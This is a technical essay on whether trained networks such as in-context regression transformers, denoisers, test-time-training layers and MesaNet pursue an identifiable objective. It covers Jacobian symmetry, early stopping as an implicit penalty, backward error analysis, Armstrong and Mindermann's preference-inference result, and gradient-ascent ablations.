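| wavelet thresholding | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |
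| DnCNN (a neural network) | 0.017 |
| TNRD (a trained diffusion model) | 0.038 |
| non-local means | 0.25 |
| BM3D | 1.22 |
| median filter | 1.50 |

The highest possible score on this scale is 4, and the spiral's matrix scores 2. Reehorst and Schniter consider all but the first far from symmetric. That seems a little too strong for DnCNN, because its score implies an antisymmetric part only about 7% of the size of the whole Jacobian. The theorem rules out an exact regularizer for DnCNN, but not one whose gradient is approximately right.

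A proposed formula for a regularizer can be wrong even when a symmetric Jacobian guarantees that a regularizer exists. Wavelet thresholding passes the symmetry test, but the gradient of the regularizer proposed by Romano and colleagues differed from x − f(x), with a normalized squared error of 0.38. Their formula also requires that slightly brightening the input brightens the output by the same factor, and wavelet thresholding didn't meet this condition accurately enough.

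In another experiment, the algorithm used a median filter to remove noise from a picture of a starfish. It settled at a point where its update was zero, but the loss it supposedly minimized didn't fall along the way. *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) still cites the impossibility theorem as the reason to reject the original interpretation.

Reehorst and Schniter show that the denoiser with the lowest expected squared error under Gaussian noise must have a symmetric Jacobian. Smart and colleagues trained their networks to minimize this error. Any network that solved their task optimally would therefore have an energy, whatever algorithm it ran inside, so finding an energy is only weak evidence about the mechanism.

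Gribonval and Nikolova answered the stricter question of when the output f(y) is itself the exact minimizer of ½‖y − x‖² + φ(x) for some penalty φ. A smooth f on an open convex domain qualifies exactly when its Jacobian is symmetric and positive semidefinite (no negative eigenvalues) everywhere. In one dimension, any function that never decreases qualifies, according to their companion paper, *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018). They also proved that some widely used methods, which shrink each coefficient according to the size of its neighbours, generally don't minimize any such loss.

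Under mild conditions, the penalty is also unique up to a constant, whereas in the previous section several losses fitted the same network. This uniqueness depends on fixing the other term of the loss, ½‖y − x‖², in advance.

Fang, Buchanan and Sulam (2023), in *What's in a Prior?*, made sure that a penalty exists by restricting the network. They build a network ψ with a single output that is convex in its input, and use its gradient f = ∇ψ as the denoiser. The penalty then follows from

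φ(f(y)) = y·f(y) − ½‖f(y)‖² − ψ(y)

For example, if ψ(y) = y²/4, then f(y) = y/2 and the formula gives φ(y/2) = y²/8, so φ(x) = ½x². Minimizing ½(y − x)² + ½x² over x gives x = y/2, which matches f(y). To find the penalty at a chosen image x, Fang and colleagues first solve a convex problem to find an input y that the network maps to x.

Even a penalty that we can compute exactly may not be the one the developers expect. Fang and colleagues wanted the penalty to be each image's negative log probability. Training the network on squared error gives a different penalty, because the average of the plausible images minimizes squared error, not the most probable image. They had to design a new training loss to recover the penalty they wanted.

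### Why a falling quantity is weaker evidence

Showing that some loss falls from layer to layer is much easier than showing that the layers follow its gradient. Along the spiral, every step of size 0.1 lowers ½‖w‖², but it also lowers w₁² + 2w₂² and w₁² + 3w₂². Knowing the gradient at every w, however, determines the loss up to a constant. With 20 parameters, matching the gradient means matching 20 numbers at each w, whereas half of all directions lower a given loss if the step is small.

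Looped attention networks provide an example. Earlier researchers found that one such network, built from units that behave like coupled oscillators, has a "pseudo-energy" that roughly falls as the network runs, and that lower values go with better answers. No one knows of a true energy for this network. Tomihari and Karakida offer another explanation, in which the loop resembles power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until the matrix's strongest directions dominate. The share of the state in the strongest 2% of directions rose to almost 40%.

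In an ordinary network, the loss may not even fall steadily from layer to layer. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) measured the classification loss after each layer of RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model that they had trained to classify film reviews. The loss stayed high until the last few layers, with a spike at layer 19. They obtained a steady fall by adding it as a constraint during training. The constraint applies only to the average loss after each layer, so a network can satisfy it with updates that are not gradient steps.

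A temporary rise in the loss doesn't rule out describing the updates as gradient steps either, if we can choose the loss afterward. Shoji and colleagues extend their construction to rules that sometimes raise the loss but always lower it over a fixed number of steps. They replace the loss with its average over that window, which falls steadily, and the updates again become preconditioned gradient steps.

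Their analysis also suggests that measuring how much a preconditioner must distort the gradient to explain an update is better than checking whether a loss falls. If the update makes an angle ψ with the negative gradient, the least distorting preconditioner that explains it stretches some directions (1 + sin ψ)/(1 − sin ψ) times as much as others. This ratio is 1 for a plain gradient step, 5.8 for the spiral with the loss ½‖w‖², where the angle is 45 degrees, and about 131 at 80 degrees. The loss falls in all three cases, but at 80 degrees the explanation relies mostly on the preconditioner.

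## What is the objective of an algorithm that only approximates optimization?

A network has a fixed number of layers, so an algorithm inside it can take only a limited number of steps and usually stops before reaching the minimum of its loss. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the two-point problem ends at w = 0.3, although the squared error is lowest at w = 0.6. We can attribute the difference to the optimizer stopping early, or we can look for another loss whose minimum is at 0.3.

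At least three things could count as the objective:

- The limiting loss is the one that the algorithm would minimize with unlimited steps. Here it is squared error, because repeating the step leads to 0.6.
- An exact loss is one that the actual output minimizes. Adding the penalty 2.5w² to the squared error moves the minimum to 0.3.
- A loss with an error model is a loss together with a rule for how far the output falls short. Here the loss is squared error, and the rule is that one step covers half the distance to the minimum.

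The limiting loss may not exist. If we triple the inputs of the two-point problem, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so the steps diverge. An exact loss always exists, because the squared distance to the network's own output is one. We have already ruled that loss out as useless for prediction, so exact losses are informative only if we restrict their form.

A single step from zero has an especially simple exact loss. Its weights, η Σyᵢxᵢ, minimize

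−Σᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ‖w‖²/(2η)

The regularized inner-product loss is the inner-product loss plus a ridge penalty that is the same for every prompt. So the definitions disagree even for the one-layer network that matched a gradient step almost perfectly. The regularized inner-product loss is an exact loss for that network, but the network's limiting loss is squared error if each repetition works on the errors left by the last one.

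Researchers who design sequence models often describe a layer by a loss with an error model. In *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026) treat linear attention and DeltaNet as approximate solvers of one regularized least-squares problem. Both layers ignore the curvature matrix of the keys, and both produce the exact solution once its inverse is restored in the right place. On the two-point problem with the regularizer ½w², for example, both then end at w = 0.5. If the layers use only the diagonal of the matrix, their solutions generally differ, so the shared loss isn't enough to predict what either layer does.

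### Early stopping acts like a penalty

The two-point problem has only one direction, so it does not show the main difficulty. If a prompt contains the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), each with output 1, the squared error has curvature 1 along the first coordinate and 5 along the second, and its minimum is at the weights (1, 0.6).

In a direction with curvature c, one gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. After k steps from zero, the weight has therefore covered this fraction of the distance:

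1 − (1 − ηc)ᵏ

Ridge regression, which adds ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, covers the fraction c/(c + λ). If we set the two fractions equal and solve for λ, we get the penalty that would have the same effect as stopping after k steps:

λ = c / ((1 − ηc)⁻ᵏ − 1)

For five steps of size 0.1, the two directions need very different penalties:

| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction covered by five steps | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.410 | 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969 |
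| Ridge penalty that matches it | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Fraction covered by ridge with λ = 1.44 | 0.410 | 0.776 |
| Fraction covered by ridge with λ = 0.16 | 0.861 | 0.969 |

No single ridge penalty reproduces both fractions. Gradient descent has nearly converged in the steep direction when it has barely moved in the flat one, so matching it requires a much larger penalty in the flat direction.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved the general result in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. If the step size is below the inverse of the largest curvature, then after k steps from zero the weights uniquely minimize the squared error plus a quadratic penalty. The formula above gives the penalty's strength in each direction. They also found that ridge regression with λ = 1/(ηk) is a fair approximation. In the limit of tiny steps, the stopped weights' expected squared error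 in estimating the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of this ridge regression. This bound only compares the two methods' accuracy, so their answers can still differ. In our example, λ = 1/(ηk) is 2, and ridge covers 0.333 and 0.714 of the distance, while the stopped weights cover 0.410 and 0.969.

The exact loss also changes with the context. If another prompt has curvature 5 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the penalties on the two coordinates swap. A ridge penalty based on prior knowledge, such as the expected size of the hidden weights, would be the same for both prompts.

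To write down the exact loss's penalty for a new prompt, we need η and k, the details of the procedure that we hoped to leave out, so the exact loss is less of an alternative to the error model than we wanted. The penalty still does better than the squared distance to the network's output, because it depends on the prompt only through its inputs. Once we know the penalty for one set of inputs, we can predict the network's answer for any outputs paired with them.

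### Estimating the penalty from the result

Suppose we know the squared-error part of the loss but not the procedure. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan et al., 2026) proposes a way to find the missing penalty. The paper studies ordinary model training, but its equations also apply to in-context learning. At the minimum of a loss plus a penalty, the two gradients cancel. So wherever an algorithm stops, the penalty's gradient must be the negative of the loss's gradient.

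In our example, five steps end at the weights (0.410, 0.581), where the gradient of the squared error is (−0.590, −0.094). Dividing the size of each gradient component by its weight gives penalties of 1.44 and 0.16, as expected. However, this division assumes that the penalty treats the two coordinates separately. The penalty ½wᵀΛw with

Λ = ( 1.30, 0.10 ; 0.10, 0.09 )

fits the same end point equally well, up to rounding.

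Rudoler and colleagues ran into this problem with a linear model of ten weights that they stopped training after 500 steps. A symmetric penalty matrix for this model has 55 unknown entries, but the final weights from one training run give only ten equations. When they combined the final weights from ten datasets, they recovered the matrix that the theory of Ali and colleagues predicts. With a single dataset, they could fit only a diagonal matrix. This matrix differed from the predicted one, but minimizing the loss with it as the penalty gave exactly the same weights as early stopping. Rudoler and colleagues therefore distinguish between recovering the true regularizer and finding one that produces the same weights.

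In-context learning makes the extra equations easy to get. We can change only the outputs in a prompt and keep the inputs the same, which keeps the penalty fixed. If we set the outputs in our example to 1, 0 and 0, five gradient steps end at (0.410, 0), but the mimic with off-diagonal entries predicts about (0.435, −0.009). When a network's predictions are close to linear in the query, we can estimate its implicit weights from its answers to many queries, as Akyürek and colleagues did.

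The method also shows when a proposed penalty is too simple. Rudoler and colleagues fitted a single ridge penalty to deep image classifiers trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Theory for linear models links dropout to a ridge-like penalty. In these classifiers, the fitted penalty explained only a small share of the squared loss gradient, and retraining with it in place of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance.

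### A loss that describes the path

Early stopping leaves an algorithm short of the minimum. Taking finite steps causes another error, even if the algorithm eventually reaches the minimum. Gradient descent would follow a smooth path, called gradient flow, if its steps were infinitely small, but each real step departs slightly from that path.

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, used a technique called backward error analysis to describe where the steps go instead. The idea is to keep the steps as they are and look for a different loss whose gradient flow passes closer to them. For steps of size h on a loss L, the modified loss is

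L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²

The extra term, (h/4)‖∇L‖², corrects for the difference between a gradient step and the flow of L. A gradient step changes the weights by −h∇L. Following the flow for a time h changes them by −h∇L + (h²/2)H∇L, plus smaller terms, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The second term appears because the gradient changes along the way. Adding −(h/2)H∇L to the flow's velocity cancels that term, and −(h/2)H∇L is the negative gradient of (h/4)‖∇L‖².

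On the two-point problem, a step of size 0.1 from zero reaches 0.3. In the same time, the flow of the squared error reaches 0.236 and the flow of the modified loss reaches 0.279. In general, for step size h, the correction reduces the error of one step from order h² to order h³. With correction terms up to order n, the error is of order hⁿ⁺², according to *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023).

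The modified loss has the same global minima as the original, so its minimum here is still 0.6. It describes the path the algorithm takes but not where it stops. The early-stopping penalty describes only the stopping point, which it makes the minimum. People use the term "implicit regularization" for both, even though on this problem the early-stopping penalty holds w back and the modified loss, which is steeper than the original, speeds w up.

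When many sets of weights fit the data equally well, the algorithm's path can also affect which one it reaches. Barrett and Dherin showed this with a model that multiplies its input by two adjustable numbers. Any pair with the right product fits a single data point, and larger steps led to pairs with smaller values. Step size doesn't have this effect in a linear implicit model that starts from zero, because any step size small enough to converge leads to the least-squares fit with the smallest weights.

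Barrett and Dherin expect their approximation to be good for step sizes below CR/M, where M is a bound on the gradient within a distance R of the starting point and C is a constant. Below this limit, adding the right number of correction terms makes the remaining error exponentially small. They could not calculate exactly where the first correction alone is best, but their experiments suggest that typical step sizes in deep learning are mostly in the range where the approximation works. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) points out that the analysis also requires the gradient to be analytic near the current weights, meaning that a power series describes it there. An absolute-error loss does not meet this requirement where an example's error is zero, because the gradient jumps there.

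For squared error, all the corrections add up to a quadratic loss with curvature −ln(1 − hc)/h instead of c. In the two-point problem, this raises the curvature from 5 to 6.93. The formula works only if hc is below 1. At hc = 1, a single step lands on the minimum, which a smooth flow never quite reaches. Above 1, the step jumps across the minimum, which a flow along one direction can't do.

Transformers can learn step sizes that are too large for this kind of modified loss. When a prompt has ten examples, each with an input of ten standard normal numbers, the best one-layer network has a step size of about 0.48 on the mean loss. The curvature in the steepest direction is typically about 3, so hc is around 1.4 and the step overshoots the minimum in that direction. The modified loss can describe the network's step in the flatter directions, but not in the steepest ones.

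### A bad optimizer or a different objective

Early stopping is one case of a general problem. An imperfect optimizer of one loss can behave exactly like a perfect optimizer of another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem for people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether a machine could infer what someone wants from their behavior, given that people make systematic mistakes.

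We can model a person with a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and limitations. The observed behaviour is the policy π = p(R). Different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same policy. For example, in one experiment, people whose social security numbers ended in higher digits were willing to pay more for goods. We would normally attribute this to the planner and call it a bias. But a perfectly rational planner would produce the same behaviour if it had an odd reward function that gave higher scores to paying more after seeing high digits.

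Watching more behaviour doesn't help, because even complete knowledge of the policy doesn't narrow down the possible reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and found that three degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Each has a counterpart for a network:

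| Planner | Reward | Counterpart for a network |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | zero everywhere | a procedure that returns the network's outputs, with a constant loss |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | a perfect minimizer of the distance to the network's own output |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | a perfect maximizer of the negative of that distance |

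Any correct pair already contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. A short piece of code can then build each degenerate pair from the policy. So no correct pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones, as long as the programming language can express these operations briefly.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. A machine that accepted this reversed pair and tried to help by maximizing the reversed reward would do whatever is worst according to the original one.

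The other half of their argument is a conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one people would accept, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their reasons are that the pair would have to specify the size of every human bias, that people's judgments of what is rational vary with culture and even with the order of questions, and that nobody has found a simple method so far. These are reasons to think the pair is complicated, but they are weaker evidence that a simpler way to generate the same behaviour exists, because human behaviour is complicated too.

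This half of the argument looks wrong for a small network. The description "one gradient step of size 0.1 on squared error, from zero" is about as short as any program that computes the same outputs, and each degenerate pair must include such a program. The rest of the argument still applies, because the true description isn't clearly simpler than the degenerate ones, and gradient descent on a loss is the same arithmetic as gradient ascent on its negative.

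If we only want to predict the network, any correct pair of loss and procedure will do, since they all give the same outputs. The choice matters when we separate the loss from its procedure, for instance to predict what a stronger optimizer with the same objective would do. On the two-point problem, a perfect minimizer returns w = 0.6 given squared error and w = 0.3 given the exact loss of the one-step network. Given the negative of squared error, it sends w to infinity.

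Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. They suggest that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

### What access to the internals adds

Their proof concerns behaviour, but researchers can also look inside a network. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong online whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless one also had a function that turned the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong later wrote a post on the question, which distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, we can observe every output for every input. With white-box access, we can also follow the algorithm, but its parts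 have no labels. With structured white-box access, we also know which parts are the beliefs, the preferences and the action selector.

Many algorithms have the same input-output behaviour, and we can attach labels such as "preferences" and "action selector" to the parts of one algorithm in many ways. Armstrong thinks that favouring simplicity works well for choosing an algorithm but poorly for choosing labels. The simplest labelling may count nearly all of the algorithm as the action selector and leave the preferences with no content, much like the planner that ignores its reward. To avoid this, we have to say more about what preferences are, for instance that they change more slowly than beliefs.

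With white-box access to the one-layer network whose step is 0.1, we can find 0.1 in the products of the weight matrices, but nothing in the weights identifies it as a step size. We can interpret it as one if we assume that the loss is a sum over examples, that the same procedure handles every prompt, and that the loss affects the update only through each example's error. These assumptions serve the same purpose as Armstrong's labels, and they are much easier to accept than assumptions about human rationality.

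We can also test a labelling by intervening inside the network, because some labellings predict effects that others don't explain. Suppose one part of a deep network computes the error yᵢ − w·xᵢ for every example, and the later layers use only these errors. If that part represents the loss, then replacing each error with its sign should turn the whole network into a minimizer of absolute error. A labelling with a constant loss doesn't predict this. No intervention can rule out the reversed pair, but we can exclude it by agreeing to describe every procedure as a minimizer.

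### Adding steps

Running the algorithm for more steps should close a gap between its output and the minimum of a loss if the gap is an error, but not if it is part of the objective. This test is easiest to run on a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, so "one more step" has a clear meaning.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained a single transformer layer in a loop on prompts with 40 examples and inputs of 20 numbers. After training with 30 loops, its output stayed at a stable fixed point when they ran it for longer, and its error was close to that of least squares. We would expect this of an algorithm with a limiting loss. But networks trained with too few loops could diverge when run for more loops than they were trained with, as could networks that received the prompt only at the start instead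 of at every loop.

A stable fixed point is also weaker evidence about the objective than it seems. Yang and colleagues explain that the network settles before the last training loop because the training loss requires the right answer by then. Their data had no noise, so the true weights minimize squared error, absolute error and most other sensible losses. Noisy prompts, or prompts with one wildly wrong output, would better distinguish between these losses.

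A loop has a unique fixed point if each pass brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) notes that this is hard to ensure in practice. For gradient descent on squared error, the step size η times the curvature c must be between 0 and 2 in every direction. The curvature depends on the inputs in the prompt, so whether the loop converges does too. A loop that diverges on large inputs may still have squared error as its limiting loss on smaller ones.

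In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved that the best looped network with linear attention and a restricted form of weights implements preconditioned gradient descent on squared error. It takes exactly one step per loop, and its preconditioner is close to the inverse covariance of the input distribution. The limiting loss is therefore clear whenever the steps converge. However, the guarantee covers only very long prompts. With two loops and inputs of five numbers, it requires about 41 million examples.

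The layers of an ordinary network differ, so we have to choose what to repeat. Von Oswald and colleagues point out in their one-layer paper that training can tune the step size for a fixed number of steps. For example, if the curvatures are 1 and 5, two steps of sizes 1 and 0.2 reach the least-squares fit exactly, because each step removes all of the error in one direction. Repeating the pair then changes nothing, as it should at a minimum, but repeating only the larger step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −4 each time.

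Comparing separately trained networks of different depths avoids this choice. In the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, shallow networks showed a ridge penalty on noiseless data, but it was gone at eight layers, so it counts as an error. On noisy data, their 16-layer network showed a penalty that depended on the task, so that penalty belongs in the objective.

Adding steps to the algorithm does not always make its objective clear. Extra steps can harm performance, and in Ding and colleagues' ten-layer network, the value of every proposed objective rose in the late layers.

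### Lengthening the prompt

We can also leave the network alone and give it more examples. A fixed ridge penalty matters less as examples accumulate, since each one adds to the squared error. The effect of early stopping depends on whether the algorithm sums the loss over the examples or averages it. Suppose that every example adds curvature 1 to the summed loss, and that three algorithms cover the same fraction of the distance at ten examples:

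| Examples | Ridge on the summed loss, λ = 14.4 | Five steps of 0.1 on the mean loss | Five steps of 0.01 on the summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 100 | 87% | 41% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 98.6% | 41% | diverges |

The three are easy to tell apart here only because we fixed the form of the penalty. If ridge regression instead adds a penalty of 1.44 to the mean loss, it also stays at 41% for any number of examples, so we need prompts with different curvatures to distinguish it from five steps on the mean loss. At curvature 5, this ridge regression covers 78% of the distance, and the five steps cover 97%.

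Networks can plateau at nearly the same level for different reasons. On very long prompts, the one-layer network with the step size of 0.48 should settle at about 48% of the correct answer because it stops after one step. The sequence networks that von Oswald and colleagues tested on regression prompts should settle at about 50% because of their spurious pairs. A better optimizer would help only the one-layer network, and separators between the examples would help only the sequence networks.

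### Changing the step size

The minimum of a loss doesn't depend on the step size, but the point where an unfinished algorithm stops does. Earlier we saw two algorithms that end at w = 0.5 on the two-point problem. One takes a single step of size 1/6 on the squared error, and the other fully minimizes the squared error plus ½w². Suppose the second takes 30 steps of size 0.1. If we halve both step sizes, the single step ends at 0.25, while the 30 steps still end at 0.5 to four decimal places.

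To change the step size in a network, we have to know where it is. In the construction for linear attention, it is a factor in the product of the projection and value matrices, so we can scale that product. In a one-layer network, this multiplies the answer by the same number whichever loss we have in mind, so the test needs at least two layers to compare different losses. In a full transformer, the scaled activations also pass through layer normalization and a nonlinear network, so the intervention may change more than the step size.

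Scaling the inputs avoids this problem without requiring access to the weights. If we multiply every input by a, including the query, and leave the outputs alone, the correct answer stays the same but every curvature is multiplied by a². For gradient descent from zero, this has the same effect on the answer as multiplying the step size by a². So when von Oswald and colleagues rescaled the inputs to their one-layer network, they were also testing its step size.

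Ridge regression also responds to the scale of the inputs, but differently from the single step. With the query 3, the single step and ridge regression both give 1.5, and exact least squares gives 1.8. If we double all the inputs, including the query, ridge regression moves closer to least squares, giving 1.71, while the single step overshoots and gives 6.

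## Does a network pursue a loss that its designers built in?

So far, researchers have had to infer the loss. But in some networks, the designers built both a loss and the procedure that minimizes it into the layers. We can then check whether knowing the loss tells us what the network does, without having to recover it first.

### Layers with a written loss

Von Oswald and colleagues designed one such layer, the mesa-layer, alongside their experiments on sequences. At each position, it fits a linear map Φ from the keys to the values of all the tokens so far, by minimizing

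½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

It then outputs Φq for the current query q. The minimum has an exact formula:

Φ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) R, with R = (Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

Inverting a matrix at every position would be slow, so the layer starts from R = λI and corrects R for each new key k:

R ← R − (R k kᵀ R) / (1 + kᵀRk)

On the two-point problem with λ = 1, R goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6. The sum of values times keys is 3, so the layer ends at w = 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, which minimizes the squared error plus ½w².

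The team also intended the layer to test whether ordinary transformers spread this minimization over many layers. If they do, a single layer that completes it should improve them. In the team's experiments, a hybrid network with one softmax layer followed by a mesa-layer outperformed the transformers. This is fairly weak evidence, because a layer that solves regression exactly should help on regression-like data even if ordinary transformers don't work this way.

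The original mesa-layer processes tokens one at a time, which makes training slow. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built a faster version and trained language models with up to a billion parameters. The layer's loss gives less weight to older pairs, and the layer minimizes it with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver for linear equations, usually in 30 steps.

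Test-time training (TTT) layers take gradient steps instead of solving the problem. In the design that Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, introduced, the layer's memory is a small model f with weights W. For each token x, the layer takes a gradient step in W on

‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

and outputs f(θ_Q x; W). The matrices θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q produce the key, value and query. They stay fixed while the network processes an input, but ordinary training sets them, along with the rest of the network. Sun and colleagues describe this training as selecting a task from a family. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes the design in the same way, with training also setting the inner learning rates. So the designers choose the form of the loss, and training chooses the in-context training set.

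Sun and colleagues measured the built-in loss in the first three TTT layers of a network with 125 million parameters. Each gradient step lowered the loss on the current token, though never to zero. As the sequence went on, the loss with the updated weights fell further below the loss with the starting weights.

### Does minimizing the loss further help?

Minimizing a network's built-in loss better can worsen its performance, which we might not expect if the network pursues that loss. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied LaCT, a test-time training design from *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) whose inner model is a small nonlinear network. They took trained LaCT models and increased the number of inner gradient steps, leaving everything else unchanged. The built-in loss fell, but performance steadily got worse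 in both language modelling and novel view synthesis, the task of predicting how a scene looks from a new camera position.

Liu and colleagues present this as evidence against the usual account of TTT layers, in which the inner steps memorize which value belongs to which key. Their explanation is that the rest of the network learned to use the result of a fixed number of steps, so extra steps give it inputs it wasn't trained on. This mismatch would hurt performance even if the loss mattered a great deal. The one-layer regression network also diverged under repeated full-size updates, even though its loss clearly matched the task.

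LaCT's inner-product loss, −v·f(k), may also contribute. It has no minimum for an unrestricted linear model. LaCT rescales its weights after every update to stop them from growing, so extra steps on the newest tokens probably erase some of what the layer stored from earlier ones.

In a trained billion-parameter MesaNet, minimizing less by cutting the solver's steps made predictions worse, especially late in the sequence. Stopping the solver at a fixed error tolerance worked as well as running 30 steps and took only about nine on average. But the model was trained with 30 steps, so the same kind of mismatch between the number of steps in training and testing could explain the worse predictions.

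Training separate networks with different amounts of minimization is more informative. With 400 million parameters, MesaNets trained with fewer solver steps did only slightly worse until the number of steps fell to five. With no steps, the layer becomes linear attention with forgetting. The team also trained billion-parameter models of both kinds. On the Wikitext benchmark, MesaNet had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text, where lower is better) of 11.49, compared with 11.77 for linear attention with forgetting. Minimizing the loss helps, but a network can achieve most of the performance without it.

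Sun and colleagues found a larger effect in networks with 125 million parameters. Perplexity fell from 14.05 to 12.35 when the layer recomputed the gradient at its current weights every 16 tokens instead of computing every gradient at its starting weights. This change would make no difference for a linear inner model with the inner-product loss, because the gradient doesn't depend on the current weights.

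Results from other designs also vary. *MemDLM* (2026) describes a training method for language models with an inner loop. Increasing the steps in the loop's first stage from two to three and then four steadily lowered the training loss, but the score on a retrieval benchmark fell from 0.684 to 0.644 and then 0.590. The extra steps were part of training, so the mismatch in LaCT doesn't seem to explain the drop. In *GradMem* (2026), a network stores its context in a few memory tokens by gradient descent on the error in reconstructing that context. With several steps, it had the best retrieval results overall, ahead of LaCT and a TTT layer. Reconstructing the context is almost exactly what the task requires, whereas minimizing a key-value loss inside one layer isn't necessarily.

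### Training with the loss reversed

Liu and colleagues then reversed the inner updates to perform gradient ascent on the loss. They retrained each of these models from scratch so the other weights could adapt. In a separate experiment, they used the key in place of the query when reading the layer's output.

They ran both experiments on three models:

- a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text and tested on 2.5 billion tokens from books
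- a LaCT view-synthesis model with 114 million parameters, which receives two images of a scene and predicts others
- ViTTT, an image classifier with 90 million parameters, trained and tested on ImageNet

| Model | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: PSNR, a measure of image accuracy (higher is better) | Images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
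| Queries replaced by keys | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

The table gives one score per model and no spread between training runs, so we shouldn't conclude that ascent is better for language. But ascent is clearly not much worse, even though the ascent models increased their built-in loss.

To explain this, Liu and colleagues write out what one inner step does to the output. Suppose the inner model is f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for everything before a final linear layer. The loss ℓ has the gradient (∂ℓ/∂f) φ(k)ᵀ with respect to W. If we write g for −η ∂ℓ/∂f, the step changes W to W + gφ(k)ᵀ. The output for the query is then

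(W + gφ(k)ᵀ) φ′(q) = Wφ′(q) + g (φ(k)·φ′(q))

where φ′ is φ after its own weights have taken the step. The last term is linear attention with φ(k) as the key, φ′(q) as the query and g as the value. The term before it comes from the weights that the layer had before the step. Over a sequence, each token adds another product gφ(k)ᵀ to W.

For the inner-product loss, ∂ℓ/∂f is −v, so g = ηv. Replacing gradient descent with gradient ascent changes g to −ηv. But v = θ_V x, and training sets θ_V. If training arrives at −θ_V, the two minus signs cancel and the layer computes the same output as under descent.

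The cancellation extends beyond one step and beyond the final layer. Negating the values v negates the whole inner-product loss, so ascent with negated values is the same as descent with the original ones. On the two-point problem, ascent with both outputs changed from 1 to −1 goes to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, just as descent does with the original outputs. The built-in loss rises in the ascent models only because we measure it against the values they learned, and it falls when measured against the negated values.

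Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proves a related result that does not require changing the values. If the inner model's last layer is linear and has no bias term, we can instead negate its starting weights and the matrix applied to the layer's output. Ascent and descent can therefore represent the same functions, so we would expect similar scores after retraining. Hu also inspected the ViTTT code and found that its ascent option reverses the updates in only one of the layer's two branches, so the other branch was still descending.

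### Squared error behaves differently

Both designs that Liu and colleagues tested use the inner-product loss. With squared error, a change of sign cancels only in the first step from zero. On the two-point problem, descent with a step size of 0.1 approaches 0.6, but ascent with negated outputs goes to 0.3, 0.75 and 1.425, and keeps growing because each step adds part of the model's current prediction, which descent would subtract.

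Hu trained a small classifier with a squared-error inner loss, using either gradient descent or gradient ascent on that loss. Each prompt contained 12 labelled examples from eight classes. Over three training runs, accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent. The direction mattered here, though the ascent version still learned a good deal. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison in a large language model with a squared-error inner loss.

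Hu also changed the inner updates of two trained language models from Sun and colleagues' TTT-Linear family, without retraining them. These models have a linear inner model and a squared-error loss. The test text was about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*:

| Inner update | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| current prediction removed from the error | 13.15 | 11.68 |
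| no updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| sign reversed | 2595.69 | 1530.27 |

The last two rows show that the models depend heavily on their inner updates. They don't establish whether the models depend on the loss, because reversing the sign of an important component would ruin most networks, whether or not that component minimized anything.

The second row says more about the loss. TTT-Linear normalizes its prediction y before comparing it with the target u, and the squared error is

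½‖y − u‖² = ½‖y‖² − y·u + ½‖u‖²

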